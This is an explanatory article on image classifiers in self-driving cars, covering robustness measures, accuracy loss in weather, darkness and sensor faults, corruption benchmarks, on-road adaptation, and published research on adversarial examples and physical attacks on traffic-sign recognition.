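# Neural network classifiers in operation: loss of robustness, runtime monitoring and autonomous-vehicle safety

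## What does a classifier do in a self-driving car, and when is it robust?

A classifier is a neural network, or part of one, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a self-driving car, or a car with driver assistance, the input is usually a region of a camera image, and the classes are things a driver has to tell apart, such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks and traffic signs. Engineers train the network on large numbers of images labelled by people instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. They then measure its accuracy on images they kept out of training.

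A classifier's accuracy can fall once the car is on the road. Fog or an unfamiliar vehicle can change the input enough to produce a wrong label, often without lowering the network's confidence score. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs or hardware change. Since no test covers every road, researchers have also developed runtime monitors, which check the network while the car is driving and raise an alarm when the car should not rely on its output.

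### From camera frame to brakes

A self-driving car's front camera captures a frame in which a person is stepping off the kerb 30 metres ahead, next to a lamp post. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of separate modules. The frame goes first to the perception module, where an object detector draws a box around each object of interest and classifies what the box contains. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides detectors into two families. One-stage detectors generally lay a grid over the image and predict boxes and class probabilities together. Two-stage detectors propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region, which is slower but more accurate.

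Next, a tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames, so that the car has one object with an identity and a velocity. According to its documentation, *multi_object_tracker*, a tracker in the driving software Autoware, already uses the class label to limit which detections can belong to the same object, and it has different motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects. A prediction module then estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Autoware's module for this, *map_based_prediction*, also requires the label as an input. The planner chooses a trajectory that fits those predictions, and the control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

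Suppose the classifier labels the person a pole. The box may be in exactly the right place, but poles are stationary, so the prediction module has no basis for extending a path into the road, and the planner may hold its speed. The planner also cannot check the label against the original sensor data. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that modules often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that modular designs have not yet shown a practical way to stop errors from building up across stages in real time. The classifier may label the person correctly in a later frame, but at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so half a second of wrong labels uses up 7 of the 30 metres.

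Some newer systems use end-to-end learning, in which one network is trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that takes images from several cameras and the car's own recent motion, writes a short line of reasoning, and outputs a trajectory for roughly the next six seconds, with a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. The reasoning may mention a pedestrian, but no stage has to label it with one class from a fixed list.

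However, a driving system described as "end-to-end" may still produce labels. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that omit intermediate perception from methods that learn object detection as an auxiliary task. The robotaxi company Waymo trains its network end to end, yet its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists objects and semantic attributes among the network's outputs. It also describes a separate onboard check of every trajectory. In an interview cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training rather than an architecture.

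Competing developers disagree about which design is safer. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that end-to-end networks trained on fleet data cope better with rare situations than hand-engineered modules do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that engineers struggle to understand the decisions of a network that goes straight from pixels to steering commands. The practical difference is narrower for classification, because a network without a label stage must still respond differently to a person and a lamp post. However, engineers have no single output from such a network that they can compare with the correct label.

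### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For logits *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the output for class *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)]

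Suppose the classifier has only three classes and the box around our person yields logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Pole | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The exponentials sum to 58.3, and 54.6 divided by 58.3 is 0.94. (The outputs add up to 1.01 because they are rounded.) The classifier's label is "pedestrian", and 0.94 is its confidence score.

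A score of 0.94 means "right 94 times in 100" only if someone has checked that it does, on data like the data the car meets. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same score. It compares the listed classes with one another and has no output for "none of these", so if the box contains a deer, the three classes still share the whole probability. Doubling all three logits raises the score for pedestrian above 0.99 without changing the ranking.

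### Three meanings of robustness

Engineers and researchers measure robustness in at least three ways, so a claim that a classifier "is robust" is hard to assess without knowing which measure it uses.

A classifier *f* is *locally robust* at a single image *x* within distance *r* if it gives the same label to every image within that distance, that is, if f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. Distance can be measured, for example, as the largest change in the brightness of any pixel. The largest *r* for which the condition holds is the robustness radius. The condition covers every image within distance *r*, including any adversarial input, which is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes training methods that guarantee the same behaviour at every point close enough to the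 training data. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) cites an experiment on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which adversarial inputs had significantly smaller robustness radii than correctly classified ones.

*Accuracy under a named corruption* is an average over many images. Engineers take a test set, add simulated fog of a given density or sensor noise of a given strength, and count how many images the classifier still labels correctly.

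*Operational accuracy* is the share of objects the classifier labels correctly across the conditions the car actually meets. If a share *w_k* of the objects appears in condition *k*, and the classifier's accuracy there is *a_k*, operational accuracy is the sum of *w_k a_k* over all conditions.

A classifier can do well on one of these measures and terribly on another. Local robustness does not require the right answer, so a classifier that labels everything "pole" has an unlimited radius at every image. A useful classifier may have a proven radius that is tiny compared with the changes weather causes. For example, a proof that covers changes of up to 2 levels out of 256 in each pixel does not cover fog that shifts large parts of the image by 30 levels.

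A classifier's accuracy in simulated fog is not evidence of its accuracy in low sun. It also does not rule out adversarial inputs that fool the classifier, because fog is very unlikely to produce the pattern of small changes an attacker would compute.

Operational accuracy is the closest measure to what a passenger cares about, but it is an average and can hide poor performance in some conditions. For example, suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time in clear weather and half the time in fog. If the car meets 1% of its objects in fog and the rest in clear weather, its operational accuracy is 98.5%. On a coast where it meets 20% of its objects in fog, the same network's accuracy falls to 89.2%.

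A detector's performance can also change between datasets. Wörmann and colleagues summarise a study by Hasan and co-authors, who tested detectors on several pedestrian datasets instead of only the one used for training. Given larger and more diverse data, specialised pedestrian detectors did poorly compared with general-purpose object detectors. Hasan and co-authors attributed this to pedestrian benchmarks with too little variety and too few people per image. The study compared image collections, not roads, but its results suggest that a high score on a single benchmark partly measures how well a detector fits that benchmark.

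### What changes on the road

Developers specify an operational design domain, which is the only set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for the field from the engineering body SAE International, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Another example is a vehicle for a military base that runs only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

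The range of examples in the training data is a second, unwritten boundary for a classifier. Distribution shift is a difference between those examples and the data the network meets in operation. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, as when a pedestrian is in fog or a failing camera adds noise to the image. In semantic shift, a known class appears in an unfamiliar form or setting. Their examples are an overturned truck and people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer data. The distinction matters in practice because noise removal or a backup sensor may help with covariate shift, but neither changes the unfamiliar form of an overturned truck.

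A novel class is a kind of object for which the classifier has no label. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes that has no dog class. Any label the network could give the dog would be wrong, so a clearer image would not help.

Researchers often call such cases out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that they or a monitor judge not to come from the training distribution. Ferreira and colleagues rightly object to equating "out-of-distribution" with "dangerous". A classifier may correctly label a pedestrian in an odd costume, and it also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. The best image classifier they list for ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects, was about 91% accurate on test images assumed to come from the same distribution as the training images.

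The operational design domain may not match the training data. An overturned truck on a dry freeway at noon is within the design domain of many highway systems but may be unlike anything in their training data. Conversely, light rain can take a car outside its design domain while the classifier still labels objects correctly. Checking that the car is within its design domain therefore does not show whether the classifier is reliable.

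### From a wrong label to harm

Most classification errors cause no harm. A hazard is a state of the vehicle and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a person in its lane without slowing down. Mistaking a pedestrian for a pole may create a hazard if the pedestrian is at the kerb, but not if they are behind a fence. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If a car is equally likely to hit someone at walking pace in a car park and at 80 km/h on a main road, the risk is higher on the main road because the injuries would be worse.

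Older safety engineering for cars concentrated on faults, such as a broken camera or a software bug, but a classifier can cause a hazard when nothing is broken. Safety standards call the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) gives as examples a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs or environmental conditions, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It divides these weaknesses into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. A road classifier that was never given a class for animals would have the first kind, and one that has a pedestrian class but misses pedestrians at dusk would have the second. In both cases a specific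 condition on the road, such as a deer or dusk, triggers the hazard.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much an undetected error matters depends on whether a person is supervising the car. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, a person must watch both the road and the system and step in when the system does something wrong. From Level 3 up, the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. In driverless operation, the car is empty or carries only passengers.

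When the classifier labels the person at the kerb a pole, a driver using driver assistance can still see the pedestrian and brake, even though no component of the car has detected a problem. This safeguard depends on the driver's attention, and ISO includes inattention at Level 2 among its examples of how a system's use can become unsafe. A driverless car has to correct the error itself. Remote staff can assist, but mostly once the car has detected that it needs help, and a confident label of "pole" would not trigger a request. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

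Level 3 has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise but must take over when the system requests it, and the system makes no request if it has not detected its own error.

The levels of driving automation are defined by the role the design gives the person, not by how well the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes all the way to a destination, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, but it is still driver assistance because the driver must watch throughout. Waymo argues that improving such a system is a "false summit" on the way to driverless operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but evidence from supervised driving is limited because it measures the car and the driver together. If the driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the classifier missed, the miss does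 not appear in crash statistics.

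## How do weather, ageing sensors and new surroundings lower accuracy?

A classifier makes mistakes even on a clear day with a clean lens. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, and tested them on other clear daytime images from the same collection. The most accurate, YOLO11m, found 76% of the labelled cars but only 55% of the labelled people. Wörmann and colleagues name distance and partly hidden bodies among the main difficulties in detecting pedestrians, and both are common in ordinary traffic. These errors occur without any distribution shift, and every cause described below adds to them.

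### Weather, darkness and glare

The early layers of an image network respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger features such as wheels or legs. Bad weather disturbs the local patterns first.

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera and adds a grey haze over the image. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera from *d* metres away is roughly exp(−βd), where β is larger in denser fog. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) gives β as 0.02 per metre for the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog. At that density, about 55% of the light from a person 30 metres away reaches the camera, but only about 14% from a car 100 metres away.

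Rain and falling snow hide parts of objects and add edges that belong to no object. Darkness reduces contrast and makes sensor noise more prominent, and the image also blurs when the vehicle is moving fast. Low sun can drive part of the sensor to its maximum value, which erases the detail there.

The amount of change in the pixels is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes alter almost the whole image but leave its local structure intact. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, alters few pixels but lowers accuracy far more.

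### Dirty lenses and failing pixels

Mud, raindrops or condensation on a lens blurs one region of the image and leaves the rest sharp. The blur stays in the same place from frame to frame, so waiting for the next frame does not help while an object is behind it. For defects inside the camera, Ferreira and colleagues list defective pixels, shifted pixels and random noise. A few bad pixels would hardly bother a person looking at the picture, but the results for impulse noise suggest that they can lower a network's accuracy.

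### Unfamiliar objects and slow change

In a semantic shift, the image may be clear. Wörmann and colleagues explain that most pedestrian detectors learn different appearances separately, so a viewpoint or style of dress that is rare in the training data may match none of the learned features. They describe a training method by Lin and co-authors that makes the features of differently dressed pedestrians more like each other and less like those of the background. Ferreira and colleagues suggest relying on attributes that change less, such as faces instead of whole bodies when clothing varies.

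Novel classes are hard to avoid because lists of classes can be short. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, found that only eight of the 80 classes in COCO, a widely used set of everyday images, are directly relevant to driving: car, truck, bus, bicycle, motorcycle, person, traffic light and stop sign. A detector with only these classes has no correct label for a traffic cone.

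Roads also change slowly while the network stays the same. Manufacturers bring out new vehicles, and authorities redesign signs and rebuild junctions. Suppose a classifier is right about 98% of the vehicle types in its training data and 70% of newer types. If the newer types grow from 1% to 15% of traffic, its accuracy falls from 97.7% to 93.8%, too gradually for anyone to notice a drop on any one day. Retraining on recent data can correct this. The driving benchmarks described below don't measure this gradual decline because they are fixed collections of images.

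### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark damages the images of a labelled test set in controlled ways. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the model for most later corruption benchmarks. It applies 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, to ImageNet's labelled validation images, which are separate from the training images. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image appears in 75 damaged versions. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well they handle damage that was not in their training data.

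Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with a baseline, an older classifier called AlexNet. Let E_{s,c} be the network's error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*, and let A_{s,c} be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c})

and the mean corruption error is the average over all 15 types:

mCE = (CE_1 + … + CE_15) / 15

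AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7%.

Corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's error rate, so a model can score well and still make many errors. ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 66% for fog, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives AlexNet's error rate in fog as 81.9%. Multiplying the two gives an error rate of 54% for ResNet-50, which is well below AlexNet's but still means it mislabelled more than half of the foggy images.

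Mean corruption error also combines how accurate a network is on clean images with how much accuracy it loses on damaged ones. By the same arithmetic, ResNet-50's error with Gaussian noise was about 71%, up 47 points from 24% on clean images. AlexNet's error rose by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50 was the better classifier in noise only because it made fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a version that subtracts the clean error first, and on that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

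Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection. Detection researchers usually report average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and draws few false boxes. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box closely enough. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes. It can fall because of missed objects, badly placed boxes or wrong labels, so it doesn't measure classification alone. The mAP of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on Cityscapes and from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO, averaged over all corruptions and severities. To explain the larger fall on Cityscapes, Michaelis and colleagues point to its many small objects. This matters for driving because distant pedestrians appear small in images.

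### Decline without a cut-off

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give a simple example of declining accuracy in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and progressively brightened the test images.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Change from previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | |
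| 2 | 80.4% | −13.3 points |
| 3 | 55.2% | −25.2 points |
| 4 | 37.9% | −17.3 points |

Where the classifier stops being reliable depends on the accuracy required. An engineer who requires 90% would set the limit below factor 2, and one who accepts 50% would set it above factor 3. The measurements are no basis for choosing between these limits. The four levels are also points on a continuous scale, and accuracy at factor 1.5 would presumably fall between the accuracies at the first two.

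No level of brightening separates correct labels from wrong ones. Rejecting every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct labels for each error caught, while accepting every original image would still let through the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues show a cat that is still labelled correctly at factor 4 and another image that is mislabelled before any brightening.

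They suggest that the least ambiguous definition of "out of distribution" is a set of images on which accuracy falls below a threshold the user chooses. This definition is clear, but it applies to a set of images and a particular network, so it cannot be used to decide whether a single frame from the car's camera is safe to use.

### Camera detectors in real weather

Mahin and colleagues trained their five detectors on images from clear days, then tested them without adaptation on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the relative fall in average precision for YOLO11m, with zero where there was no fall.

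| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Mean of the four classes | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, lowering their mAP by 50% to 63%. YOLO11m's detection rate for people dropped from 55% to 36%.

The headline figure for night probably overstates the effect of darkness. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet these two classes make up half of the mean. For cars and people alone, the fall is about 27%. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar fall of 28% when they trained a detector on daytime BDD100K images and tested it on night images from the same collection. However, they used a stricter overlap rule and different classes. The two datasets in the newer study also come from different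 cameras and streets. YOLO11m detected buses better in fog than in clear weather, an improvement that the fog probably did not cause.

The effect of rain is harder to measure because images labelled as rainy can show anything from a damp road to a downpour. Michaelis and colleagues found almost no loss on the rainy images in BDD100K, where the score fell from 27.8 to 27.6, but they noted that many of these images show only a wet road.

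Gohari and colleagues also covered glare, using one research car to record 25 combinations of route, weather and light. On a campus route, the detector YOLOv8 scored 41.7 in good light, 30.9 in snow and 29.7 in direct sun. Its lowest score was 12.9, on an unlit highway. However, each combination has only 30 labelled images. A much larger model, SAM3, scored higher in campus fog (68.9) than in good light (49.6), so differences in image content can outweigh the effect of the weather.

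Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, avoided this problem by adding simulated weather to the same scenes. They tested three detectors in 4,201 combinations of fog, low light, rain, snowfall and snow on the ground, and required an F1 score of at least 0.65 (F1 combines the share of vehicles found with the share of boxes that are right). YOLO11s scored highest in clear conditions, at 0.78, and met the requirement in 3,007 combinations, against 2,266 and 489 for the other two. But with medium fog and the strongest darkening, it fell to 0.643 and failed, while the others just passed. A ranking from clear weather is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong for some combinations of weather and light.

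Confidence scores are not a reliable sign of lost accuracy. In a real night scene from ACDC, Li and colleagues show that Faster R-CNN placed a box almost exactly around a train but labelled it a bus with a confidence of 0.999. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and the share of boxes that were correct. For Faster R-CNN, the gap grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while for the three YOLO detectors it stayed below 0.03 in every condition. But the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score, and at night YOLO11m missed almost two in three pedestrians.

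### Lidar and blocked sensors

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but bad weather does. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists three effects: pulses weaken on the way, droplets and snowflakes create false points, and fewer points remain on each object.

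Detectors trained in clear weather can perform poorly in real snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested lidar detectors on CADC, a Canadian dataset recorded in winter. For cars, detectors trained on clear data from KITTI, a German dataset, scored between 6.8 and 18.4. Adding snowy CADC data to the training raised the scores to between 32.6 and 45.8, and training on CADC alone gave 47.9 to 56.9. Some of this gap comes from the sensor, since KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and CADC's has 32. But the number of beams cannot explain the whole gap, because detectors trained on clear data from nuScenes, which also used a 32-beam lidar, did no better, scoring between 5.9 and 16.4.

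More snow does not always lower accuracy. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, sorted real lidar scans by the amount of snow in the air and found that five detectors became better at finding cars as the snowfall grew heavier. The falling snow itself did reduce accuracy, since filtering out the flakes improved average precision by 6.7% on average on the snowier of their two datasets. But cars in heavier snow returned more laser points. Yang and Bos attribute this to the snow lying on the cars, which makes them larger and scatters light back to the sensor better than shiny paint does. The study covers only cars, and the effect may not apply to pedestrians, who do not collect a thick layer of snow. The results are a good reason to distrust comparisons that sort images by weather alone.

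Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) simulated blocked sensors in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. They blurred parts of the camera images using real patterns of lens dirt and deleted lidar points at random, then ran the BEVFusion detector without retraining it.

| Sensors in use | Clean mAP | Blocked sensor | mAP when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | Camera | 20.9 |
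| Lidar only | 64.7 | Lidar (heavy loss) | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | Camera | 65.7 |
| Both | 68.5 | Lidar | 50.1 |

This detector relies mainly on lidar, so a second sensor helps a lot when the camera is dirty but much less when the lidar fails. With the lidar blocked, the combined system did worse than clean lidar alone would have done. Deleting lidar points at random is also less harmful than real fog, which removes distant points first and adds false ones.

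### Do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

Researchers rely on simulated corruption because real bad-weather data is scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has only 101 images (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026), and ACDC has 4,006 across its four conditions (*ICM*, 2026). Researchers can make simulated sets as large as they want. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes KITTI-C, which applies 27 types of corruption to camera and lidar data at five severities. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similar benchmarks built on nuScenes and Waymo data, and Robo3D, which includes sensor failures.

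Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the substitution directly. They took many networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, and compared their scores on the 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC. The overall correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For particular conditions it varied widely:

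| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The last result is unsurprising, because a brightened daytime picture looks little like one taken in the dark. The result for fog is more worrying, since synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

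Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable proxy for real ones. Networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so synthetic tests are fair for choosing between networks, but a network may lose different amounts of accuracy on each. In the densest simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell by almost half, from 36.4 to 18.7. In the real fog of ACDC, the Faster R-CNN that Mahin and colleagues trained lost no accuracy. The real fog may have been thinner or the vehicles closer, but nobody can tell from the scores. Simulations can also omit some effects entirely. Yang and Bos point out that lidar snow simulations mostly add flakes to the air and leave out the snow on the cars.

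### What better training recovers

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Michaelis and colleagues repainted each image in the style of a random painting, which changes textures but keeps shapes, and trained on both the originals and the repainted copies. Accuracy on clean Cityscapes images stayed the same. The average score under corruption rose from 12.2 to 17.2, recovering about a fifth of the loss caused by the corruptions. The method recovered about two fifths of the loss in the densest simulated fog and about an eighth on real night images.

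Training a classifier on images with the expected damage is more direct, but the benefit is narrower. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and co-authors in which the benefit of training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds.

Larger networks also help, but in 2019 they mostly raised scores on clean and corrupted images by about the same amount. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a bigger feature extractor, its score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean COCO images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones, so the gap stayed at about 18 points.

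The large pretrained models of 2026 improve accuracy further. Over the 24 difficult scenarios that Gohari and colleagues averaged, YOLOv8 scored 34.2 and SAM3 scored 56.1. They credit attention, a mechanism that lets a network use context from the whole image when local texture is unreliable. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to attention. SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, so the researchers used it to label unlabelled images from their recordings and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's average rose to 50.2 with no loss of speed. The training and test images came from the same recordings, so some of that gain may come from training on the same routes and cameras. Even SAM3 scored only 26.8 on the unlit highway. Gohari and colleagues consider SAM3's average too low for safety-critical driving and recommend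 adding lidar or radar.

### Adapting on the road

A network can also adjust itself during operation, without labels. The simplest method recalculates the statistics used in batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each feature *x* to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and a pedestrian produces a value of 14. The rescaled value is 1. If darkness halves every value, the pedestrian produces 7, which the old statistics rescale to −0.75, as though the feature were below average. Dark images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and using these statistics makes the rescaled value 1 again. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) re-estimates the statistics from just 32 corrupted images.

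The method can undo a change that affects a feature evenly, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. It also assumes that the next image will resemble recent ones, an assumption that fails when a car drives out of a tunnel into low sun. Other methods update the network's weights as well. *CD-Buffer* (2026) tests one on simulated fog with visibility down to 50 metres and on the real weather in ACDC. For lidar, *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* lists adaptation among the existing remedies and finds that robustness often remains limited once the point cloud is badly damaged. Adaptation also cannot add a label for a new class. A car on the road has no correct labels, so it cannot directly measure whether an adjustment has made its classifier better or worse.

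## What can tampering and hardware faults do?

Fog and dirt on a lens change an image regardless of which classifier processes it, but an attacker can tailor the change to the classifier, so that even a very small one may produce a wrong label. Bit flips in the memory of the computer running the classifier can also cause errors.

### Why a chosen change works and a random one doesn't

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one takes an image of 10,000 pixels and labels it "pedestrian" if the total is positive and "pole" if negative. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for the image of our person at the kerb is 50.

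An attacker now changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 256, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 100. The score becomes −50 and the label becomes "pole", although nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference. In general, if the attacker changes each of *n* inputs by ε and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score moves by εmn.

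If each pixel goes up or down by one level at random, the effects mostly cancel. The typical net change is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the score stays close to 50. The effect of a chosen change grows with the number of pixels, *n*, while that of a random change grows only with √*n*. Images are so vulnerable to chosen changes because they have many pixels.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved more generally that, for an input with *d* dimensions, a change in a random direction must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen change that alters the label to have the same effect. This also holds for non-linear classifiers if the boundary between classes is not too curved, and their experiments on deep networks closely matched the estimate.

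The analysis also covers an attacker who can work only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions. This attacker needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest possible one. In the example above, an attacker who controls 100 of the 10,000 pixels must change each by more than 50 levels instead of half a level. This is one reason attacks on real objects tend to use visible patterns.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. Their method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in that direction. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the handwritten digits they altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits. Training on altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left it between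 86% and 90%, as the linear example would suggest, since random changes tend to cancel out.

Researchers dispute whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were unusually non-linear in the directions an attacker would choose. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews other explanations, including *non-robust features*, which are patterns that help tell classes apart but that a small change can disturb. The linear example proves that many tiny changes can be enough to cause an error, but it may not fully explain the errors of a modern detector.

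Goodfellow and colleagues note that one altered image often misleads several networks, even if they have different designs or training data. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a publicly available network and try it on a car whose software is secret.

### Attacks on signs and road markings

An attacker outside the car cannot edit the camera's pixels, so a physical attack alters something the camera will record. The alteration has to work from many distances and angles. Some attacks hide a real sign from the classifier or change its label. Others use an ordinary-looking pattern that the classifier labels as a sign. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a network identifies black lines painted on the road as a lane.

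*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested printed patches on a real speed-limit sign. Four networks each classified the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and were right in 6 of the 16 cases. With a new training method, they were right in 12. These distances are very short for a moving car. The patches also targeted fixed models rather than the networks under test, so an attacker with direct access to the improved networks might fool them more often.

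*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an attack that used a display of infrared light in front of real signs, at distances from 5 to 20 metres. The attack had a high success rate against the network ResNet-50 at every distance, but worked better against ConvNeXt small from farther away. The wrong labels for a 30 km/h sign included a 70 km/h limit.

End-to-end planners, which have no separate label stage, are also vulnerable. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches on such planners using recorded driving data. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. They had much less effect on another planner, GTRS-Dense, but that planner did badly when the attack could change the pixels directly.

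### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. At the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, UC Irvine researchers presented a much broader study, which the university describes as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands (UC Irvine, 2025). They tried three representative attack designs from earlier academic work. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they transferred poorly to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

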